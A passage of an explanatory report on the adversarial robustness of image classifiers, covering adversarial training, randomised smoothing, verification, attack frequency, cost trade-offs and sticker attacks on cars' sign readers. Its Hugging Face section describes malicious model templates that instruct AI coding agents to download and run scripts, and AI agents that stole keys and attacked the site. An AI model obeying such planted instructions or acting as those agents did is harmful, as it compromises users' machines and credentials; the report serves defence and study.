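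Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, and better methods could change it. Using the formula to choose the model size already let Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with the same amount of computation and a network less than a third as large. Their explanation for the ceiling is more convincing, because they examined the pictures that the model got wrong. The record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify these, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others now looked like a different class. Assuming people would correctly classify every picture that the model did, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%.

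So at this budget, an attack on a robust model sometimes changes what the picture shows, and no classifier should be expected to recover the old label. Excluding the 727 pictures, the model's accuracy is 79.5% and estimated human accuracy is 96.5%. Three researchers judging their own model's mistakes are a very small sample, but the remaining 17-point gap is much too large for bad pictures to explain.

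### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without comparing it to that of an ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Pictures | All robust models, against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design | All robust models, against the best ordinary model | Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model |
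|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ε = 8) | −7.6 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (ε = 8) | −17.5 | −29.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet (ε = 4) | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |

The first column comes closest to measuring the effect of adversarial training itself. It is approximate because Bunzel often had to use a related design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap narrows to 14.0 points. The other columns also reflect differences in design and training data, but they are relevant to a manufacturer who could buy the best ordinary classifier.

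A gap of a few percentage points in clean accuracy can also mean many times more errors. On CIFAR-10, the record robust model misclassifies 6.3% of clean images and the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%, so the robust model makes more than twelve times as many errors.

### Randomised smoothing

A better attack might still find more errors in a classifier after adversarial training. Randomised smoothing rules this out within a known distance of a picture. It builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on every copy and returns the most common answer.

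Suppose f answers "stop" on a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half. Then no change to the picture shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. R is called the certified radius, and it measures distance as the square root of the summed squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof depends on how much the noise overlaps. When an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by r. If r is small compared with σ, the new cloud covers mostly the same pictures as the old one, and f gives the same answers on those pictures. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, and the share of "stop" votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In this example, the share is still 63% at r = 1 and reaches 50% at r = 1.16. This is the same noise-to-distance formula as before,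 but for a vote over noisy copies it gives a minimum distance to the nearest change of answer, whereas for a single model it gave only a maximum.

The argument uses nothing about f except p, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the weights and knows σ. The attacker can follow the gradient to a picture that f gets wrong, but g returns f's majority answer across the whole cloud, and no change shorter than R can change that majority. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can choose the noise, for example by tampering with the random-number generator. It also covers only g, so if the manufacturer runs f by itself to save time, f may fail after a tiny change.

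In practice the operator can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes it. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this gives the following radii.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
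|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Certifying the radius of 1.16 takes 688 copies if all are classified the same way, and more if any are not. If a car's computer processes the copies one at a time and needs a millisecond for each, a car moving at 50 km/h travels almost ten metres before the computer finishes. Processing many copies at once would be faster, and a prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies, but *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names the time needed for both prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

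Smoothing also lowers accuracy. A larger σ gives a longer radius for the same p, but it adds more noise to the picture, so p falls. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found this trade-off inherent in the method. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tight guarantee for Gaussian noise and applied it to ImageNet. Its classifier was certifiably correct on 49% of photographs for changes shorter than 0.5. At the time, smoothing was the only approach that had given any guarantee for ImageNet, but 0.5 is a short distance. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 4, as the ImageNet attacks on RobustBench are allowed to do, moves it by about 6.1.

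A certificate shows that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* describes adversarial examples surrounded by a region in which the smoothed model certifiably gives the same wrong answer. If a car's model reads a sign as "speed limit 50" with a certificate, the sign may still be a stop sign that someone has altered by more than the certified radius.

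### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove, without changing the classifier, that it makes no errors within the budget. A verifier takes the weights, a picture and a budget, and calculates limits on the network's output. For the original two-number classifier and the clean stop sign, a budget of 0.05 lets x₁ range from 0.55 to 0.65 and x₂ from 0.45 to 0.55. The lowest possible z is 4 × 0.55 − 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10, so the classifier always outputs "stop". With a budget of 0.08, the lowest z is −0.08, and the verifier returns the picture that produces it as a counterexample.

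In a deep network, these limits get looser with every layer until they are too loose to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem into cases and calculates tighter limits for each, but the number of cases can become very large.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that current tools compete on. The largest network is VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights, and its tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Most of the other networks are far smaller, and the two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each. One set of problems uses three classifiers of German road signs with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights, perturbation budgets from 1 to 15, and a time limit of up to eight minutes for each picture.

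Networks are easier to verify if their designers train them for it, but this training lowers their accuracy. The competition includes networks trained with the best current methods for this. The table gives results for one design, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

| Pictures | Budget (ε) | Clean accuracy | Proved correct within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
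| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

At ε = 8, the record-holding adversarially trained model classifies 93.7% of clean pictures correctly and resists every known attack on 73.7%. Proving robustness at the same budget currently requires a model that misclassifies more than 40% of clean pictures. Across all six networks in this set, about 5% of the 60,000 attempts timed out.

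These proofs also hold against an attacker who has the model's weights, but each covers only one image and the inputs close to it. A proof also may not match the running program exactly, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to a boundary that rounding determines which side they fall on.

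### Training on damaged and varied pictures

Natural perturbations aren't chosen to cause errors, so a method that improves average performance is enough to reduce the risk. The simplest method is to damage the training pictures on purpose. AugMix, a widely used version, applies several random chains of simple edits to each picture and blends the results with the original. It also penalises the model for giving different answers to different versions of the same picture.

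RobustBench has a separate list for models tested on CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Some models are in both lists, so their results can be compared directly. The figures are from RobustBench, and the networks differ in size and design.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 95.8% | 89.1% | Not listed |
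| Adversarial, with ε = 8 | 92.2% | 82.8% | 66.6% |

The best two models on corrupted pictures get 92.8% right, only about four points less than on clean ones. One combines varied edits with added noise, and the other combines the votes of several networks. Unlike adversarial training, these methods don't seem to reduce accuracy on clean pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* (2019), which introduced the ImageNet-C test, had already found three methods and network designs that improved accuracy on corrupted photographs without reducing it on clean ones. These methods also don't require attacking every training picture, the step that makes adversarial training take so much computation.

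This training leaves a model vulnerable to perturbations that an attacker finds by searching. Under a very small attack, the noise-trained ImageNet network that Rusak and colleagues tested was less than half as accurate as an adversarially trained one. The model also remains vulnerable to natural perturbations that its training did not include. One model on the RobustBench list was trained on Gaussian noise, which is also in the test, according to an accompanying note, so part of its 85.0% score comes from having trained on a kind of noise used to test it.

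The range of countries that the training photographs come from also matters. The largest of the verified road-sign classifiers, trained on German signs, correctly classifies 96.5% of German test pictures, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only the kinds of sign that the countries share. Adding photographs from Belgium and China to the training data might close that gap, but adding artificial fog to the German photographs probably would not.

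### Attacks designed for the defence

A model's score under attack is a reliable measure of robustness only if the attack is strong. AutoAttack makes models comparable, but the designer of a new defence knows in advance which attacks it uses, and a defence can defeat those attacks without removing the errors they are meant to find. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a better test.

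MeanSparse, an addition to adversarially trained models, shows the difference. It removes small variations in the network's internal features. The table compares three models with and without it, using scores from the CIFAR-10 list and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

| Original model | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the 2024 record | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
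| CIFAR-10, an earlier record | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, the best model | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

All three models seemed to improve by one or two points, but the gains disappeared under the adaptive attack. The attack replaced the added step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did against obfuscated gradients in 2018. Bunzel's benchmark still uses the higher figure and lists the MeanSparse version as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.3%.

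Other defences lost much more. One that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, and a related model fell to 0.2%. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list score below 2% even under the standard test.

Designers can do this testing themselves. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes an extra classification step that compares a picture's features with typical features for each class. Its designers found that the first version looked robust only because it disrupted the gradients. They changed the design, then attacked it through two smoother stand-ins for the model and with a method that uses no gradients, and counted the worst result. In this test, the new step raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 58.3% to 60.6%. This evaluation is much better than running AutoAttack alone, but the gain is about as small as MeanSparse's, and an outsider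 might remove it with a different attack.

A reader can often spot a bad evaluation without running anything. Accuracy should never be higher against an attacker who has the weights than against one who doesn't. It should also never rise with the budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. If either happens, the stronger attack was badly designed, and the true accuracy is no higher than the lowest figure found. RobustBench lists a defence that scored 71.3% when AutoAttack had full access. Adding attacks transferred from the defence's base model reduced this to 64.2%, below the 66.6% that the base model scored on its own.

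Testing with a very large budget is another way to check whether an attack works. With ε = 128, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so a model with ten equally common classes can't get more than 10% right. If a paper reports 30% accuracy at that budget, its attack isn't working. Accuracy that keeps falling as the tester adds PGD steps is also a warning, because it means the attack was stopped before it converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and others, which includes this convergence check, adaptive attacks and the use of several kinds of attack.

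The size of the test matters when models have similar scores. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses results from attacks on robust ImageNet models, measured on 1,000 random photographs. A score of 58% on that many photographs has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is too wide to determine which of two leading models is better.

Overestimates of robustness are common enough that a new defence deserves suspicion until outsiders have attacked it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, the researchers who introduced AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models and found that the reported robustness of most was more than ten points too high. Researchers continued to re-evaluate defences in 2025 and 2026, including those that use an image generator to clean up a picture before classifying it.

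### Changes outside the specification

All of these methods protect against changes specified in advance, but a real attacker need not keep to the specification. Two specifications that both sound like "small changes" can also differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value allows a total Euclidean distance of up to 1.74, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. RobustBench's other common limit allows a total distance of only 0.5, but the attacker can concentrate it on one value and change that value by 127 out of 255. A model that resists every change within one limit can therefore fail against changes within the other. The choice of network can help somewhat. Singh, Croce and Hein found that a different set of first layers made their ImageNet models more robust to kinds of change the models had not been trained to resist.

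Visible changes are usually far outside any certified radius. For example, a sticker might cover 10 × 10 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph, about 0.2% of its area. If it changes each color value there by half the full range, the altered photograph is at an ℓ2 distance of 8.7 from the original. The ImageNet certificate by Cohen and colleagues covers distances up to 0.5. Engstrom and colleagues found, using handwritten digits, that rotations and shifts also fool models trained to resist pixel changes.

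A valid proof of robustness can miss an attack made through the training data. Suppose the road-sign classifier contains the blue-square backdoor from the first section. A verifier could prove that the classifier reads every clean stop sign in the test set correctly, even when each pixel value changes by up to 8. The blue square changes some values by far more than 8, so the proof doesn't cover it and the backdoor still works.

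## How often do such attacks happen, and when does a robust model pay for itself?

In the publicly known attacks on machine-learning systems, people mostly use simple tricks, such as blurring a logo, wearing a wig or hiding malware in a model file. Nobody knows how many cleverer attacks go unnoticed. A robust model is worth using when the attacks it stops would have done more harm than the extra mistakes it makes on ordinary inputs. That can be true even if attacks are rare, as long as each one does enough damage.

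### Phishing pages

*Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) points out that journalists and policymakers often fail to distinguish research problems from real-world threat models. Adversarial examples are certainly an unsolved research problem. To find out whether criminals use them, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

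They then studied the records of a security company's phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a real site, such as a bank's login page, to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page and sends the pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it checked hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to the analysts. Two of the researchers went through these until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples, after about 4,600 pages. The rest of the pages they reviewed were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a site had a new logo.

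The attackers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes several on one page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the picture on 20 and left out the name on 16. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading the text on a page.

The figure of 100 in 4,600, or about 2%, covers only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it doesn't measure how often phishers attack the detector. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have given a confident wrong answer and no analyst would have seen the page. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some attackers had computed gradients, because they couldn't tell from a finished page how someone had made it. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute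 gradients.

There are good economic reasons to expect crude attacks, though. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious pattern in common, not optimising an adversarial example.

The model is also often only one of several obstacles for an attacker. Before classifying content, Facebook's spam defences check whether a program is operating the account, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether it behaves like a spammer's. The first check blocks rapid repeated queries, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. Both make it much harder to search for an adversarial example by querying the model.

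Query counts can also be a misleading measure of how much work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score. The winning team made only 320 queries, but its two members took 42 days. The third-place team, a single person, made 608 queries and finished in 12 days. The fourth-place team made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that needed little human effort.

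### Wigs, masks and deepfakes

ID.me, which verifies identities online for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to NIST. People trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of somebody else. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

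The 80,000 attempts include only those ID.me noticed, so the count leaves out any that succeeded undetected. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of checks. The count does show that large numbers of people will attack a model when money is at stake, and that they don't need to know anything about its weights.

In the more technical cases that NIST lists, researchers evaded several malware detectors and got past an email filter by training a surrogate of it. NIST notes that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

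### Malicious model files in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported many fake copies of the language model Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

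On 26 November, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how they worked. Two of the models had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. The attacker then changed the chat template, a short script that this software applies to every prompt, so that the model began each reply with a command to unpack and run the program. The other three had templates containing instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

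Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that is a minimum. The scan covered only what was online on one day, and two days earlier Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories belonging to an AI agent that was publishing fake models to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that investigators found no real victims of that agent. All five models the scan found also contained added programs or instructions. A scan of this kind could easily miss a backdoor in the weights, like those that Dabholkar and colleagues' agents planted, because such a backdoor adds neither.

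An attacker who controlled the site itself could do more harm by replacing files that many people already trust. This concern is realistic because Hugging Face confirmed in July that an AI agent had attacked it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*).

Adversarial training would not have stopped the malware, because the malware doesn't depend on the model making an error on an input. A manufacturer that downloads a public model has to check the files.

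### What outsiders can reach

Attacks are only possible where outsiders have the necessary access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems at work about what access outsiders have to those systems. The anonymous survey had 43 questions and ran from April to July 2023. The researchers recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities, and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. About 9% of participants worked in the car industry or for its suppliers.

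The table gives the share of all participants whose answers met the requirements of each attack. Some participants did not answer every question, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Can submit inputs and has the model | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Can submit inputs, without the model | 34.6% |
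| Copying the model | Can submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
| Direct poisoning | Can reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Can reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |

Limits on queries were usually either strict or absent. Outsiders could make no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and an unlimited number in another 16% or so. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with published black-box attacks, most of which need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, as it was for about 24%.

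Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases, but more than 40% of these participants took at least some of it from public sources, where an attacker may be able to plant malicious data before the company collects it. About 48% of all participants fine-tuned somebody else's model. If that model is public, the attacker already has most of the weights, even though the participant may regard the finished model as closed.

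Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often give the attacker too much access. That seems fair for 2023, but the answers are self-reported, exclude theft, and cover only the routes the participants knew about. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America. The survey measures how often an attack is possible, which is weak evidence of how often anyone tries one.

### The case for cheaper measures first

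Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not start by making their models robust. A robust model makes extra errors every day, even when no one attacks. Raff and colleagues also estimate that training one takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing, far more than the roughly ninefold increase for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. The loss of accuracy is the stronger part of their case.

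In a 2025 revision, Raff and colleagues keep their grid of three attack types and three levels of access. One of the attack types, "inversion", covers attempts to extract the training data or copy the model.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

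"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent. "Impractical" ones need so much information that the attacker would do better with another method. For example, somebody who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record. "Solvable" attacks have good remedies other than a robust model, such as differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that the outputs reveal little about any one person's data. A robust model would be an important defence only in the two "realistic" cases. The researchers based these labels on their own judgement of an average company, and they expect exceptions.

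They recommend restricting use, signing data and auditing predictions. A company can restrict use by requiring a credit card or a security key before anyone can query the model, and by adding hand-written rules that are hard to evade. It can also retrain every few months, so that an attack stops working before the attacker gains much. Retraining gives limited protection, though, because the new model tends to share many of the old one's errors.

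The road-sign manufacturer would use a secret key to compute a digital signature from each photograph and its label together. The training program checks the signatures before it uses the data, and the check fails if somebody has changed a photograph or label since it was signed. A photograph doctored before it reached the manufacturer still gets a valid signature, and so does a wrong label from a dishonest contractor. But the attacker can then affect only new data, and the manufacturer can go back to an older signed version if it discovers the problem.

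To audit predictions, the manufacturer takes a random sample of the classifier's answers and has experts label the same pictures. Every successful attack is an error, so the share of answers that are successful attacks can't exceed the error rate. If the experts check 3,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that this share is below about 0.1%. If the classifier is normally wrong 5% of the time, the audit can only limit the share to about 5%, and the experts also have to judge which errors look deliberate. Raff and colleagues recommend such audits even to companies that aren't worried about attacks.

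Raff and colleagues still recommend robust versions of the riskiest models used by governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. In their eight case studies, robust models were most useful after data had been stolen, or when the product contained the model and a determined attacker could take it apart. One example is the antivirus program Cylance, which anybody could buy and study at home. A car that carries its own sign classifier is in the same position. They also expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest option eventually, as companies improve their ordinary security.

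### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues compare the cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model and p the share of inputs that are attacks. A normal error costs cₙ and an adversarial error costs cₐ. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its average cost per input is

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

The robust model has a lower accuracy, A − z. Suppose it is equally accurate on attacks and on ordinary inputs. Its average cost is then

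(1 − A + z) × (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

Setting the two costs equal and cancelling the terms they share leaves cₐpA = z(cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp). The robust model is therefore worth an accuracy loss of up to

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

With A = 0.95, p = 0.01 and equal costs, the acceptable loss in accuracy, z, is 0.0095, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as a normal one, the acceptable loss rises to 47.7 percentage points. In 10,000 predictions, the ordinary model makes 495 normal errors and 100 adversarial errors. Those 100 cost as much as 10,000 normal errors, so even a very inaccurate model would have a lower total cost if it stopped enough attacks.

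The table gives the acceptable loss in percentage points for an ordinary model with 95% accuracy.

| Share of attacks (p) | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.94 | 8.6 | 47.5 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 | 86.4 |

The robust models in Bunzel's benchmark were on average 7.6 points less accurate than similar ordinary models on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. This loss is acceptable if attacks make up 0.1% of inputs and each does 100 times as much harm as a normal error, but not if each does only ten times as much.

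The cost ratio varies a lot between uses. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves a bad loan. An ordinary borrower may pay some of it back, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. On the road the ratio may be closer to one, because missing a stop sign is equally dangerous whether snow or a sticker caused the mistake. However, an attacker can choose the sign where a mistake does the most harm.

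Spreading the extra training cost, D, over N predictions reduces the numerator from cₐpA to cₐpA − D/N. The published equation has a sign error here, subtracting the cost of attacks on the robust model instead of adding it. Suppose training costs an extra $50,000 and the model makes ten million predictions, or half a cent per prediction. If a normal error costs $1, an attack costs $100 and p is 0.1%, the acceptable loss of accuracy falls only from 8.6 to 8.2 percentage points. If an attack also costs $1, the result is negative, and the robust model isn't worth training even if it loses no accuracy.

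### How well the assumptions hold

The calculation treats p as fixed, like the rate of snowfall, but attackers decide how often to attack. If somebody publishes a sticker that works, p could rise from 0.1% to 1% within days. With a cost ratio of 100, the acceptable loss would then rise from 8.6 to 47.7 points, and the manufacturer can't train and test a new model that quickly. A good defence may also persuade attackers to give up or try something else, such as knocking the stop sign over. A company should therefore calculate the break-even for the p it would face once an attack became known, as well as for last year's p.

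Raff and colleagues suggest that nobody has observed white-box attacks in the wild because they are so hard to carry out. Another possible reason is that successful attacks are the least likely to be noticed. Even an audit can miss rare attacks. If p is 0.01%, a random sample of 3,000 predictions contains no attack about 74% of the time. If each attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a normal error, that p would still justify a loss of 8.6 points.

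Their choice of cases also makes attacks look rarer, because they left out incidents that relied only on human effort, such as the one involving the chatbot Tay. Most known attackers work by hand, though, and a company loses the same amount of money whether a fraudster used a gradient-based attack or a physical disguise.

The evidence against two of their labels has grown since 2023. They considered it unrealistic to steal a model by querying it, because an attacker could more easily build one. The distillation campaigns that US agencies described in September 2026 suggest that several companies found it worthwhile. They also dismissed poisoning, partly because an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere. Souly and colleagues used only 250 documents, and signatures would not have caught them, since they would have been poisoned before anyone collected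 them. This is a reason to spend more on checking data and finished models, but not on adversarial training, which doesn't address poisoning.

The assumption that favours robust models most is that they are as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. A more realistic version lets attacks fool the ordinary model a share s of the time and the robust model a share f. The robust model is then worth having if

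cₙ(1 − p)z < cₐp(s − f).

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model's error rate on clean pictures is 5.8 percentage points higher than that of the best ordinary model. It classifies 73.7% of attacked pictures correctly, while an ordinary model gets none right. If 1% of inputs are attacks, an error on an attacked picture has to be about eight times as harmful as an error on a clean one before the robust model is the better choice. If 0.1% are attacks, it has to be about 79 times as harmful.

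Those scores apply to attackers who change each pixel value by at most 8. The phishers and fraudsters in this section had no such limit, and nobody has shown that this kind of adversarial training would stop attacks that use a cropped logo or a wig. If it doesn't, s and f are equal for these attacks, and no loss of accuracy is worthwhile, however frequent or costly the attacks are.

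## What should a safety-critical system be designed to withstand?

A break-even calculation can help a manufacturer decide whether a robust classifier's benefits outweigh its extra errors on average. But even the better classifier will sometimes misread a sign, and the car has to stay safe when it does. Its designers should plan for both bad weather and attackers who look for weak points. These need separate analyses, because the failure rate in ordinary driving doesn't predict what an attacker can do. Some controls help with both, especially a second source of information and a safe response when the reading is uncertain.

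### Failure rates and opponents

Safety engineers estimate how often a system will fail dangerously in the conditions where people will use it, and add protection until that rate is acceptable. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, defines four levels by failure rate. For a system that works continuously, the third level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take about four months to do this, and the test would have to start again whenever the manufacturer retrained the cars' classifier. Engineers therefore usually combine several parts, each with a failure rate high enough to measure, and calculate how often they will all fail together.

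Security engineers ask who might want to cause a failure, how they could do it and how much effort each method would take. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the idea of a "work factor" from computer security. Since a perfect defence is usually impossible, the defender tries to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. In their tests on deployed systems, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's weights. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop accepting inputs after several suspicious ones. This suits an online service better than a car, which has to keep reading signs throughout a journey.

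The two approaches also lead to different priorities. Suppose low sun causes most of a classifier's errors, and a certain pattern of stickers would also cause an error, but nobody has used it yet. A safety engineer would work on the errors from low sun first. A security engineer would want to know how easily somebody could find the pattern and copy it onto a thousand signs.

### When five pictures fail together

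A car photographs a stop sign many times as it approaches. Suppose the classifier misses the sign in 1% of frames, and the car fails to stop only if the classifier misses it in all five frames that matter. If the misses are independent, the chance that the car fails to stop is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

A sticker stays on the sign in every frame. If it makes the system miss the sign in 90% of frames, the chance of missing it five frames in a row is 59% if the misses are independent, and higher if they tend to occur together.

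Fog also lasts longer than one frame, so the calculation can be badly wrong even without an attacker. The table shows three classifiers that each miss about 1% of frames on average.

| When the classifier misses the sign | Chance of missing all five frames |
|---|---|
| In 1% of frames, at random | 1 in 10 billion |
| In 60% of frames in fog, which affects 1% of approaches, and in 0.4% of other frames | About 1 in 1,300 |
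| In every frame in fog, which affects 1% of approaches, and never otherwise | 1 in 100 |

A test that measures only accuracy per frame can't distinguish these classifiers. The manufacturer should instead count whole approaches, separately for each kind of weather.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Taking more frames does little to prevent it, but a second source of information can help if it fails for different reasons. If the camera and the second source each miss 1% of signs independently, the chance that both miss the same sign is one in 10,000. But if a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the second source fail, that chance rises to about one in 1,000.

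Inconsistent predictions across video frames can still give a useful warning. Evtimov and colleagues found that when a physical adversarial object is filmed, the model's output comes close to the attacker's goal in some frames and is far from it in others. They suggest treating this inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack. Drifting fog or a wet lens could produce the same pattern, so the inconsistency may not reveal the cause, but the car can slow down either way.

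### Stickers on real cars

A roadside attacker needs access to the scene but not to the running model. They can design a sticker at home using a public model, print it and put it on a sign without touching any car.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs, made without access to the target model, consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving.

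*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, tested how far such results extend. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands, of which two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a classifier and built each one on two surrogate models. They then tested each of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign in three drives.

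In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One of these used an attack that had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car. An attack's success on research models was therefore a poor predictor of its success on the road.

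Three of the four cars kept detected signs in memory, which makes hiding attacks harder. When Wang and colleagues showed these cars a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, the cars still had it in memory. A sticker has to hide the sign from such a car at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has a 90% chance of working at each, independent of the others, it hides the sign on only about 35% of approaches. The two successful attacks fooled a car that had this memory, so their stickers must have worked all the way to the junction.

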